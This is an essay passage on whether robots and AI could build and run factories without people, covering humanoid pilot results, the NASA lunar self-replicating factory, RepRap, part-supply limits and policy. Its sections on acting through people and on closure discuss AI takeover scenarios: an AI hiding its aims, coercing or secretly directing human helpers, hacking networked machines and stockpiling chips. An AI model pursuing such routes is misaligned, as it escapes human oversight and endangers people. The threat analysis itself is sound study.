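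Narayanan also told Cotra that one sign against his expectation of slow progress would be AI that learned from games and simulations and then did well at messy real tasks. A robot controller that could learn most of its skills in simulation would not need the years of practice that held back self-driving cars, so people would lose the time they were counting on to learn from its mistakes.

### Whether firms will skip steps

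A plant that spends months on supervised production may lose orders to one that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have long raced to cut corners on safety and that governments know how to end such races. They took place in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation, because companies could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents. Inspections, standards and legal liability moved that cost back onto the companies.

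Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. They think safety helped cause these results, but a handful of companies is too few to establish that. Tesla, which they also describe as aggressive, was still in business, though facing lawsuits. The example is most convincing where a regulator can take away a company's permission to operate, as happened to Cruise.

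They cite social media as a case where this did not work. When a car crashes, investigators can usually find out whether the product was at fault. The harms of a social media feed are much harder to trace, so companies had less reason to be careful and regulators were slow to act. A robot crushing someone's hand is like the car crash. The gradual loss of workers who could run a plant without AI is more like social media's harms, since no single company causes it and there is no accident to investigate.

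Narayanan and Kapoor allow that regulators could also act too late if adoption were fast enough, but they have not seen rapid adoption in high-stakes work. OpenAI seems less sure that ordinary regulation will be enough. Its *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that would let the world act together, including by slowing the most advanced AI development when needed.

On rivalry between countries, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a country that is careless with AI mostly suffers the accidents itself. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. However, they leave out military AI, so their answer doesn't cover the military side of the race between states that Kokotajlo fears. A factory that builds warehouse robots might also be able to build robots for an army.

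## Two views on which factory robots matter less

Two groups consider factory robots a low priority. One thinks physical work will hold robots back for so long that self-building factories are a distant concern. The other thinks a dangerous AI could cause harm without them, mostly through people. The two groups want governments to do very different things.

### Lee's case for a long delay

Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. He bases his forecast on years of reporting on delivery robots and self-driving cars. In his debate with Cotra, he gives a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

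Lee gives the example of Starship, whose wheeled delivery robots carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he went to see them at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The hardware already worked, and the company has grown a lot since then, but most places still have no such robots. Lee isn't sure why. He suspects that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable, that people had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch earns little. Similarly, when Waymo's cars handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, nobody could predict how long they would take to reach 99.99 percent.

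Lee expects humanoids to take longer still, as much because they need frequent repairs as because they lack skill. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to its maker, a low purchase price won't make it worth having. After a prototype has all the physical abilities of a person, he expects another 10 to 20 years before 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots are at work.

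In the meantime a simpler machine is usually the better purchase. An arm bolted to the floor can do 90 percent of a task more cheaply, as long as a person sets the box of parts beside it. Lee thinks companies will automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs in this way and keep paying people to do the rest. The remaining work is spread across many places. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there can't do a task, and others have to climb telephone poles or move through crawl spaces to connect cables. Even if automation removes 99 percent of the labour in a job at a remote mine, the mine still has to employ at least one person to do the rest.

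Lee's other argument concerns tacit knowledge, the skills people have but have never written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. He suspects that chip makers have already automated most of their routine work and employ their remaining workers largely for this unwritten knowledge.

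This argument is strong if an AI suddenly loses its human engineers, but weaker if automation is gradual, as Cotra expects, because the engineers would still be there to correct the machines.

### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992, and a company he founded sold thousands of robots to factories. His September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* explains why he expects profitable, dexterous humanoids to be more than ten years away. Most robot hands still use suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

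Companies hope that learning will solve the problem. Figure and Tesla, which both make humanoids, announced plans to train them on video of people using their hands, much as developers train language models on text. Brooks replies that learning succeeded with speech, images and text only because engineers already knew how to capture the right signal. Speech recognition software, for example, first cuts a recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that keep what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. A video of a hand picking up an egg shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press.

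Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been anaesthetised, and she fumbles and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks thinks that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas the usual training method links each sensor reading directly to an action. If so, robots would need a different way of learning as well as better data.

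In an interview quoted by Scientific American, the roboticist Ken Goldberg raises another doubt about video. He says that pictures of people doing things don't show their detailed motions, and that recovering three dimensions from two is generally very hard.

Brooks makes a good case that video alone leaves out something important, but his ten-year forecast is less secure. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. A robot that is slow for the same reason could still be worth using if it were cheap and worked through the night. Engineers can also add touch sensors. Brooks himself describes an MIT experiment in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand. The robot hand copies the person's movements, and its touch sensors record each contact. Brooks also has a commercial interest in the question, since his current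 company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to persuade investors who preferred humanoids.

Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports Figure's claim that its humanoids completed 56 percent of household trials in 30 homes they had never been in, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. That data evidently helped a great deal, which is some evidence against Brooks's argument if it is mostly video. But the tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had already pointed out that a robot can fold a towel without feeling its fingers, because it can see whether it has a good grip. Striking a match would be a harder test of Brooks's claim.

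### Results from factory pilots

Factories have begun to publish results from humanoid robots on real production lines. Nearly all the figures come from companies with a stake in the robots, and few include a comparison with human workers.

At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids load parts into machines. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, while a skilled worker takes about 15 and a fixed robot arm can take as little as 10. The robots succeed more than 98 percent of the time, but at 90 attempts an hour, even a 2 percent failure rate would mean almost two failures an hour. The robots have run for about 1,000 hours in a year. If that is the total for the whole group, it is less than one full-time worker would put in.

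Small plants that change products often may accept humanoids' slower pace, because refitting a fixed arm for every new part is difficult. UBTech, a large Chinese humanoid maker, also sells flexibility more than speed. It told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). A person has to change the robot's hands between tasks. UBTech aims for 80 percent by 2027. A financial analyst quoted in Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026) thinks that could be enough, since robots need no breaks or holidays.

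At some narrow jobs, robots already work faster than people. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the G2, an industrial robot from PIABOT Robotics, which tapped holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. At an electronics plant, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to the company. By the $3/n$ rule used above for commissioning a robot cell, this run supports a claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 760 tasks. That is good for a pilot, but a robot working at the same pace could still make two or three errors a day without exceeding that rate.

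A longer trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's robots loaded over 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 running hours during an 11-month deployment. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* calculates this as just under 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and notes that carmakers publish almost no human times for comparison. The robots did a single task, placing sheet-metal parts, in an area that people had prepared for it.

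BMW has since begun testing a newer Figure robot on a harder job, moving components from containers into trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans" but developing quickly, according to AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*.

Companies publish even less about how often people have to step in. In November 2026 Xiaomi released a sped-up video of two humanoids sorting interior panels at its car factory for 8 hours and 5 minutes. One of them dropped a panel, and a third robot picked it up. Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* points out that Xiaomi did not disclose whether people helped, how long the two recharging stops lasted or how many panels ended up in the right place. In July the success rate for this job was 90 percent. If it was still that low in November, someone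 or something had to correct one panel in ten, and the robots had not really replaced a worker for the shift.

### Whether bodies or control are the main limit

Cotra leans towards thinking that today's humanoids are of little use because of their software rather than their hardware, as she thinks was also the case with self-driving cars. If she is right, an advance in software could make many existing robots useful at once, and the long wait Lee expects for better hardware would be much shorter.

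Several of the pilots support her view. The Kuavo robots could not hold parts steadily at first. Engineers fixed this with about 15,000 training grasps, adjusting the grip force and the learning software as they went. On another Xiaomi job, inserting threaded fasteners, the success rate rose from 90.2 percent in March 2026 to 98 percent in July. In Spain, the car-parts maker Novares showed a humanoid a task 12 times in 11 minutes. The robot then completed 200 cycles by itself in an hour, according to Innovation Post's *Novares testa l'umanoide Unitree in fabbrica*. The Siemens packaging task needed far more recordings, though soft, tangled bags are probably much harder to handle.

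Other faults were in the robots' bodies. According to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*, a circuit board in the forearm that linked the robot's main computer to its wrist caused failures during the BMW trial, and the robot had to be redesigned so that the main computer drove the wrist motors directly. Better training would not have fixed this fault. Batteries are another weak point, though they are improving. Xiaomi's robots worked for about three hours between charges, and UBTech claims eight hours for its newest model, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026).

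Control also improves slowly when it depends on experience from real factories. City News Service reports that training a general-purpose model typically takes tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, but only about 500,000 suitable hours exist worldwide. Skills also don't transfer easily. The Chinese company Aitu says its robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97 percent of the time, but that figure is for one type of fabric and one product. Xinhua quotes Aitu's general manager as saying that humanoids still cannot run a whole production flow without people.

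Despite his forecast, Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would persuade him that he was wrong.

The pilots fit Lee's account of the next few years better, since each robot does one job at one station, usually slowly. They are weaker evidence for a delay of 50 years. Some of the shortcomings he lists, such as short battery life and unsteady grasping, shrank noticeably during 2026. Repair costs over several years of use matter most to his argument, and nobody has yet published figures on them.

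### Acting through people, networks and biology

On the other view, an AI doesn't need a body to get physical work done, because it can hire people. Software can already send messages, make payments and write programs. People have better hands than any robot, and most of them will do physical work for a wage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this furthest, arguing in 2022 that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a moderately good channel to the outside world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power and ending its dependence on human infrastructure. In his example, the AI uses biology and a helper who doesn't know that an AI is giving the instructions. Lee's worn elbow motors would not matter in this scenario because the AI would never need ordinary robots.

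Critics say the example skips the long stretch between an early laboratory success and replacing power stations and chip plants, when people would have time to notice and respond, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. They add that an AI might do better by cooperating with people, who are good at physical work and willing to build it more computers. That last point is not very reassuring if, as Kokotajlo fears, an AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed people. The rest of the disagreement is about how much a very intelligent system could invent without years of experiments. Cotra and Lee also disagree about this, and no current evidence settles it.

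A more modest version of the view requires no new technology, only people who act on an AI's behalf. The AI might hire, persuade or threaten them, or direct them through their employer. Lee accepts much of this. He thinks an AI model could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks this kind of control could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can.

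Cotra imagines such an arrangement with millions of robots and only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee thinks it would need closer to tens of millions of people, because of all the scattered jobs. Cotra guesses that AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people today. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would become a serious concern. While it stays in the millions, an AI would need whole industries to keep working for it.

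These numbers apply to keeping an AI civilisation going. An AI would need far fewer helpers, and perhaps none, just to do damage or gain control of one institution. Many factories, utilities and hospitals run machines that take commands over a network. An AI that broke into such a network could misuse robots that nobody had put under its control. On this view, factory robots still matter, but as one of many possible targets.

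### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar, in their Forethought note, try to estimate how much AI could raise physical output by directing human workers, before robots replace them. They multiply three gains:

- Better workers, about 2 times. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and advice from AI might bring everyone up to that level or beyond it.
- Better-run organisations, about 3 times. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
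- More manual workers, about 2 times. People whose office jobs AI had taken over could move into physical work.

$$2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$$

They round this down to about 10, and treat it as a one-time gain.

The estimate is very rough, and Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain about the size of each gain. Multiplying the first two gains also counts some of the same improvement twice, because top firms are productive partly because they employ better workers. These firms may also own better machines, which advice over a phone can't supply. Twice as many manual workers would need more tools, space and materials. If the three gains were 1.5, 2 and 1.5, output would increase by a factor of 4.5 instead of 10.

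Even the lower figure would be an enormous change, and the number of humanoids is small by comparison. City News Service reports that China expects to ship 62,500 in 2026. If each did 40 percent of a worker's job, the middle of UBTech's range, they would add the labour of 25,000 people, or 75,000 if they worked three shifts a day. An AI system that advised workers through their phones could reach that many people at a few large companies. In the near future, AI could probably affect much more physical work by directing people than by controlling humanoids.

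### What each view implies for policy

If Lee and Brooks are right, governments have time to treat learned controllers much like other new machinery, collect accident and performance data, and write rules from experience. Strict limits on robot factories would mean giving up cheaper and safer work to prevent something that may be decades away. The main precaution would be to track the number, cost and repair record of humanoids, so that a sudden improvement did not surprise regulators.

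If a dangerous AI could work through people and networks, limits on factory robots would give little protection, because the AI would not need the robots. Governments and companies would have to concentrate on the AI system itself, testing it before it got access to money, messaging or the internet. They would also need better network security, and banks, employers and laboratories would have to check who was really placing an order or giving an instruction. These measures would have to be in place before robots became capable.

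The two views conflict most over human workers. For Lee, every job that machines can't do keeps AI dependent on people. On the other view, an AI would try to use the people in those jobs, and poor robots would give it more reason to recruit them. Reserving some essential jobs for people to keep AI dependent on them would therefore help only if the workers knew where their instructions came from and could refuse them.

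Both views could be right, with robots improving slowly while AI takes over directing human workers much sooner. In that case, rules for systems that direct workers are more urgent than rules for robots. If a factory owner requires months of supervised running before a learned controller may move one fenced arm, the owner should be at least as careful with software that directs 200 workers through headsets. The arm's emergency stop cuts its power at once, but switching off the software would not cancel the instructions workers were already following.

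## Can a factory make all the parts of another factory?

A robot that assembles another robot completes only the last step in making it. Before that, someone has to cast the frame, cut the gears, wind the motors and make the chips. People who see robots building robots as the dangerous step assume that machines will eventually do all of this. A production system's closure, the share of its own needs that it can supply, measures how close the system is to that point.

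### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on whether a machine could reproduce. One objection was that the machine would need a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) explains his design. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up parts, throws back any that aren't the one it needs next, and joins the right ones together. When the second machine's body is complete, the first machine copies its tape onto the new machine's blank one and switches the new machine on. This avoids the endless regress because the machine copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't need to describe itself.

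Von Neumann described this machine only informally. His proof concerns a different model, a grid of squares. Each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern in such a grid could build a copy of itself. The proof removes the logical objection, but it has little bearing on how hard a real machine would be to build.

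Von Neumann's robot builds its copy from a sea of ready-made parts that are already quite complicated. He knew that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. For example, a robot could "reproduce" without making anything, just by pushing a fuse into an otherwise finished twin. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) adds that he ignored fuel and energy, and that the chassis alone would have needed an estimated 32,000 parts.

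Engineers have since built small robots that copy themselves from ready-made parts. One from 2003 assembled a copy from a few prepared subsystems in 135 seconds. In 2005 another team made stacks of motorised cubes, held together by electromagnets, that could build similar stacks if someone kept supplying cubes. At MIT, Amira Abdel-Rahman makes inchworm-like robots from magnetic modules. A program calculates how many robots a job needs and controls when they build more. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, the roboticist Hod Lipson says that such robots can't multiply out of control because people have to make the modules, but that later robots might make their own.

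### Matter, energy and information

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team studied whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself from lunar soil. The section of its report called *Feasibility* divides closure into three requirements:

- Matter closure: the system can make and assemble all of its own parts.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so.
- Information closure: it can direct all the work without outside help.

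A system can meet one requirement and fail another. The lunar factory could have matter closure without information closure if people on Earth steered it by radio. A car plant run by a very capable AI would have information closure, because the AI could direct the work, but the plant couldn't make its own bearings or electricity. Better AI mainly improves information closure, and it improves matter closure only once the AI also controls machines that make the missing parts.

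The NASA team estimated that a full description of the factory would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. A cheap memory stick now holds more than that, so storage is no longer an obstacle. But someone would still have to write the description, including know-how that engineers have never written down.

For parts, the team asked whether the factory could make every kind, enough of each kind, and all of them fast enough. Closing a gap usually means adding a machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with $N$ kinds of parts, and making each kind requires on average $r$ further kinds that are not yet on the list. If $r$ is below 1, the full list has

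$$N(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

kinds of parts. At $r = 0.5$ the list doubles, and at $r = 0.9$ it grows tenfold. At 1 or above it never ends, and the factory can't achieve closure.

### The lunar factory

The team's main design starts with a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Each year it was meant to make another 100 tonnes of its own components. The team estimated the mass of each subsystem:

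| Subsystem | Task | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | Extracting elements from soil | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Solar canopy | Supplying electricity | 22 |
| Paving robots | Melting soil into floor slabs | 12 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | Putting parts together and moving them | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Mining robots | Digging and hauling soil | 4.4 |
| Fabrication, except electronics | Casting and cutting parts | 0.1 to 20 |
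| Central computer | Directing the work | 2.2 |
| Radio beacons | Helping robots find their position | 1 |

These add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. The team called its figures crude and chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly that much. The one-year copying time was also a trial value. The lower total excludes equipment for making electronics, which is listed separately at 3 tonnes. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, gives 7 tonnes for the same equipment.

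According to the appendix, the seed would contain roughly a million parts, averaging 100 grams each. A casting robot would make plaster moulds at about one part every 30 seconds, and a laser would trim the castings. Two other processes would produce thin metal sheet and insulating fibre. To prove that these four processes were enough, the team would have had to list every part and show how the factory made it. That would have taken tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system, and the team called it "beyond the scope of the present study." Instead, it argued that machines consist mostly of familiar parts such as bolts, shafts and springs, which the four processes can make. This is reasonable for bolts, but it doesn't establish that the factory could make its most precise parts.

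The team did calculate whether the soil held the right ingredients. For each element $n$, it worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of machinery:

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

Here $O_n$ is the element's share of the machine's mass, $I_n$ is its share of the soil, and $E_n$ is the fraction that processing recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Lunar soil is 6.8 percent aluminium but only 14.4 parts per million copper. A machine that was 30 percent aluminium would need about 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the aluminium. If it was also 1 percent copper, the copper would require about 750 kilograms.

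The same soil can supply all the elements, so the amount needed depends on the scarcest one. The team's design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A factory with the 84 elements common in American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. In both cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms was enough for more than 90 percent closure, so most of the digging would be for the last few percent. On Earth, ores concentrate the rare elements, so a factory would require much less digging, but it would need mines in many places.

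In principle the seed would import nothing, but the team concluded that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95 percent of each copy on the Moon and send the rest from Earth. These imports, called "vitamins", would be light parts that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The often-cited range of 90 to 96 percent closure comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves, so it is not an estimate for the lunar factory.

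A later proposal, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), starts with a system that cannot make all of its own parts. People would operate the first machines remotely, and the system would make more and more of its own parts over about 20 years. As little as 12 tonnes of equipment would have to come from Earth.

### What four percent adds up to

A 100-tonne factory that makes 96 percent of its own mass has to import 4 tonnes for each copy. If the number of factories doubles ten times, one factory becomes 1,024, of which 1,023 are new. They need

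$$1{,}023 \times 4 = 4{,}092 \text{ tonnes}$$

from outside. More generally, a factory of mass $M$ with closure $c$ needs $M(1-c)(2^n-1)$ tonnes of imports for $n$ doublings. Half of the total, 2,048 tonnes, goes into the last doubling alone.

Imports have to double as often as the number of factories does. If outside suppliers can deliver only 400 tonnes a year, the system can add at most 100 factories a year, however many it already has. Once it reaches that limit, it grows by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling. Raising closure to 99 percent would increase the limit to 400 factories a year but wouldn't remove it. For the doubling to continue, the suppliers would have to expand at the same pace, or the factories would have to make the imported parts themselves.

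Still, 4,092 tonnes is a small amount in world trade, and a single cargo ship can carry more. Mass is a sensible way to measure closure on the Moon, where every kilogram has to arrive by rocket, but on Earth it is a poor measure of how much a factory depends on parts from outside, because the parts that are hardest to make are often small and expensive.

Suppose the 96 tonnes that the factory makes are castings and frames worth \$5 a kilogram, and the 4 tonnes it imports are chips, sensors and bearings worth \$1,000 a kilogram. The factory's own parts are then worth \$480,000 and the imports \$4 million, so closure by value is only 11 percent. If the factory has a million parts and the imported ones weigh 10 grams each, it imports 400,000 of them, so closure by part count is 60 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a factory with 96 percent closure by mass can have much lower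 closure by part count or value.

All three percentages also don't show which parts are missing. A robot with 99 percent of its parts still can't move if it lacks a motor controller.

### RepRap

The best-known attempt to build a machine that makes its own parts is RepRap, a 3D printer whose designs are free to copy. It melts a plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath started the project in 2004 and accepted that the printer would need people's help to reproduce. Jones and colleagues compare it to a clover plant, which needs bees to reproduce and rewards them with nectar. Similarly, people assemble the printer and are rewarded with the other things it can print.

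The first production model of the RepRap, built in May 2007, had a frame of threaded steel rods held together by plastic parts. A commercial machine printed the plastic parts because no RepRap existed yet. The builders bought the rods, screws, belts, motors and electronics, and could run the machine from an old computer's power supply. They chose parts that people could find cheaply anywhere in the world.

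*Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) describes a printer that made a set of its own plastic parts. People used these to build a second printer, which worked and printed one of its own parts. By Sells's count, the first printer made 48 percent of the second's parts, excluding fasteners. Including the screws and nuts would lower the figure. The share by mass was probably lower too, since the plastic parts are light compared with the steel rods and motors.

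Sells thought a revised design could reach 67 percent, and that new print heads for resin, flexible plastic and a conductive alloy might bring it to 94 percent. The remaining 6 percent would include motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics, and the printer could not move or melt plastic without them. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70 percent and planned to print circuits, "though not their electronic chips."

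About 4,500 of the machines existed after two and a half years, so the design spread even though the machines could not make all their own parts. But according to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), hardly any owners print printers for other people, because a mass-produced one costs much less. Specialised suppliers can be cheaper than a self-copying machine, even one that works. A company that wants cheap robots therefore has little reason to make every part itself, though it may well want its suppliers to automate.

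### Robot factories today

Robots have helped make robots for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant in Yamanashi Prefecture in which industrial robots would make other industrial robots "virtually without human intervention" (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). FANUC expected to produce about \$70 million worth of robots and other electronic equipment in the first year with 100 supervisory staff. Within five years it hoped to produce \$300 million worth with 200 staff, less than a tenth of the usual number for that output.

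Freitas and Zachary hoped this would start a cycle in which using robots to build robots made them cheaper, lower prices increased sales, and the extra sales paid for more automation. More than 45 years later, industrial arms are a mature product whose output is growing slowly. The FANUC figures were plans, and they measured labour rather than closure, since a plant can run with very few workers and still buy most of its parts.

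UBTech's humanoid factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, has brought the phrase "robots building robots" back into the news. It opened on 12 September 2026, covers about 14,000 square metres and is meant to produce over 10,000 robots a year. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) is an AI-written summary of a report by the Chinese outlet Pandaily, so its details need some caution. According to the summary, the advertised rate of one robot every ten minutes is so far based on a simulation and a very recent start-up.

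The press reports describe the following division of work:

- UBTech's Cruzr robots, which move on wheels, unpack and stack components, refill bins, load parts and carry them between stations.
- Driverless vehicles and forklifts also move materials.
- Automated screwdriving stations fit more than 2,000 fasteners in each robot and record how tightly they turned each one.
- Robot arms and other manipulators help with final assembly.
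- Finished robots run through more than four hours of tests, then pass through a tunnel where cameras look for faults in the outer panels.
- People work beside the Cruzr robots, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg.

These reports don't make clear how many people work there or what they do. Another humanoid robot plant, in Foshan, may give some idea. Xpert.Digital, a marketing blog and so a weak source, describes engineers there adjusting the workstations, wiring delicate electronics by hand and clamping finished robots into test rigs. People may do the wiring in Liuzhou too, since loose cables are awkward for robots to handle.

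The Liuzhou factory both makes and uses Cruzr robots, so its products could work in the next factory. So far, though, the robots mostly do the carrying. The NASA team proposed a series of progressively harder tests for a robot that copies itself. First, the robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would do the same. The robot would then also make other useful products. Later it would receive only metal bars and sheets, and finally only ore and soil. The reports from Liuzhou do not show Cruzr robots passing even the first test, because the robots rely on people and other machines for much of the assembly.

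UBTech's sales depend on outside parts suppliers as much as on its own assembly line. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that UBTech's vice-president, Pang Jianxin, told the press that Chinese robotics owes its position to local industry that mass-produces complex gears, actuators and sensors.

### How many robots the parts would allow

If robot makers buy their parts, the output of the suppliers limits them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, compare the world's yearly production of each component with the number a humanoid needs. Their ceilings assume that every unit goes into humanoids:

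| Component | Humanoids a year that current supply would allow |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast with little turning force, and the reducer lowers the speed and increases the force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the report's parts list uses six, so there are enough for at most 500,000 of these robots a year. Cameras don't limit production, since factories make 7 billion a year.

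Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so the ceiling is about 30 times actual output. Output may be rising fast, as Vesti.bg reports that UBTech alone sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026. But the company's total revenue for those months was \$178.8 million, or about \$11,000 per robot, so the count probably includes many small or simple models.

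In practice the ceiling is lower than 500,000, because industrial arms and other machines use the same parts. More dexterous robots would lower it further. The current version of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies built similar hands, each robot could need three times as many reducers.

The limit can also rise. Reducer makers must work to tolerances of micrometres, but they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to be at least four times today's level by 2030, and think a sudden rise in demand could bring it to 10 to 30 times today's level, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They assume people run the factories, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots helping to build them.

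The shortage of reducers is therefore a reason to expect a delay of a few years rather than a lasting barrier. People would also still have some control through the supply of reducers. An AI that ran every humanoid assembly plant but no reducer plants would have to stop production soon after reducer deliveries stopped.

### Why chips are the hardest part

Chip makers work to tolerances of nanometres, about a thousand times finer than those of reducer makers, and a speck of dust can ruin a chip. They need clean rooms, extremely pure materials and machines that only a few companies can build. Those machines contain precise parts from other specialised suppliers. Adding a chip plant therefore adds a great many new kinds of parts, so $r$ in the parts-list formula goes up sharply.

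This explains why designers of self-copying machines have repeatedly treated chips as a separate problem. The NASA team listed chip-making equipment separately and named microelectronics as a likely import. Its estimate of 3 to 7 tonnes also dates from a time when chips were far simpler. An arm that replays a stored path needs only basic electronics, but the learned controller in the Siemens packaging trial ran on a graphics card. A factory run by such a controller needs modern chips, and so does the AI that directs it.

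But chips are light, so an AI or its owner could stockpile them. If a factory needed 100 kilograms of chips, enough for 1,000 factories would weigh 100 tonnes and fit in a warehouse. The system could expand for years without making any chips. It would start to fail as the chips wore out, which takes five to seven years for graphics processors, according to AI Impacts. A system that depended on outside chip plants could not last indefinitely without them, but it might still build a dangerous number of machines before it failed.

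### Why an economy can be closed when no factory is

The world economy makes all of its own machines, including lathes, excavators and chip plants, and takes in almost nothing from outside except sunlight. So a system of factories can clearly make all of its own parts, as long as people count as part of the system.

How closed a system is depends on where one draws its boundary. A boundary around the Liuzhou plant excludes the suppliers of gears and sensors, while one around all Chinese manufacturing includes them but still excludes some foreign mines and chip-making equipment. Single factories rely on outside suppliers because specialisation lowers costs. A bearing plant that supplies thousands of customers can afford machines that no robot maker would buy for its own use. The NASA team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and nobody has determined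 it since.

The fear that a single robot factory could run out of control therefore has little support, because its suppliers could halt it by stopping deliveries. This argument is much weaker against Davidson and Hadshar, who expect machines to reproduce as a group across many factories. That would require AI to run a large part of industry.

Trade also makes a factory's inability to produce all its own parts a weaker safeguard. An AI with money could buy the parts its factories can't make, as every manufacturer does. Suppliers could stop it by refusing to sell, just as workers could by refusing to work, but only if they noticed a problem and agreed to give up the income.

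### Observations that would settle the matter

Several things that companies could measure would show whether closure is rising:

- A group of robots assembles a working copy of every machine on its own production line from bought parts, and the copy does the same. This would pass the first NASA test for a whole line. It would leave the supply of parts open.
- A robot maker publishes the share of its parts that come from plants where machines do nearly all the work, by mass, by value and by count. A rise in mass alone would mean little.
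- Robots keep a reducer or bearing plant running through a major breakdown and a change of product, without people stepping in. Routine production is easier and would be weaker evidence.
- A chip plant maintains its output for a year without its engineers, and the spare parts for its machines also come from automated plants.
- An automated plant stops taking deliveries as a test. If it shuts down within weeks, it was living off its stocks.

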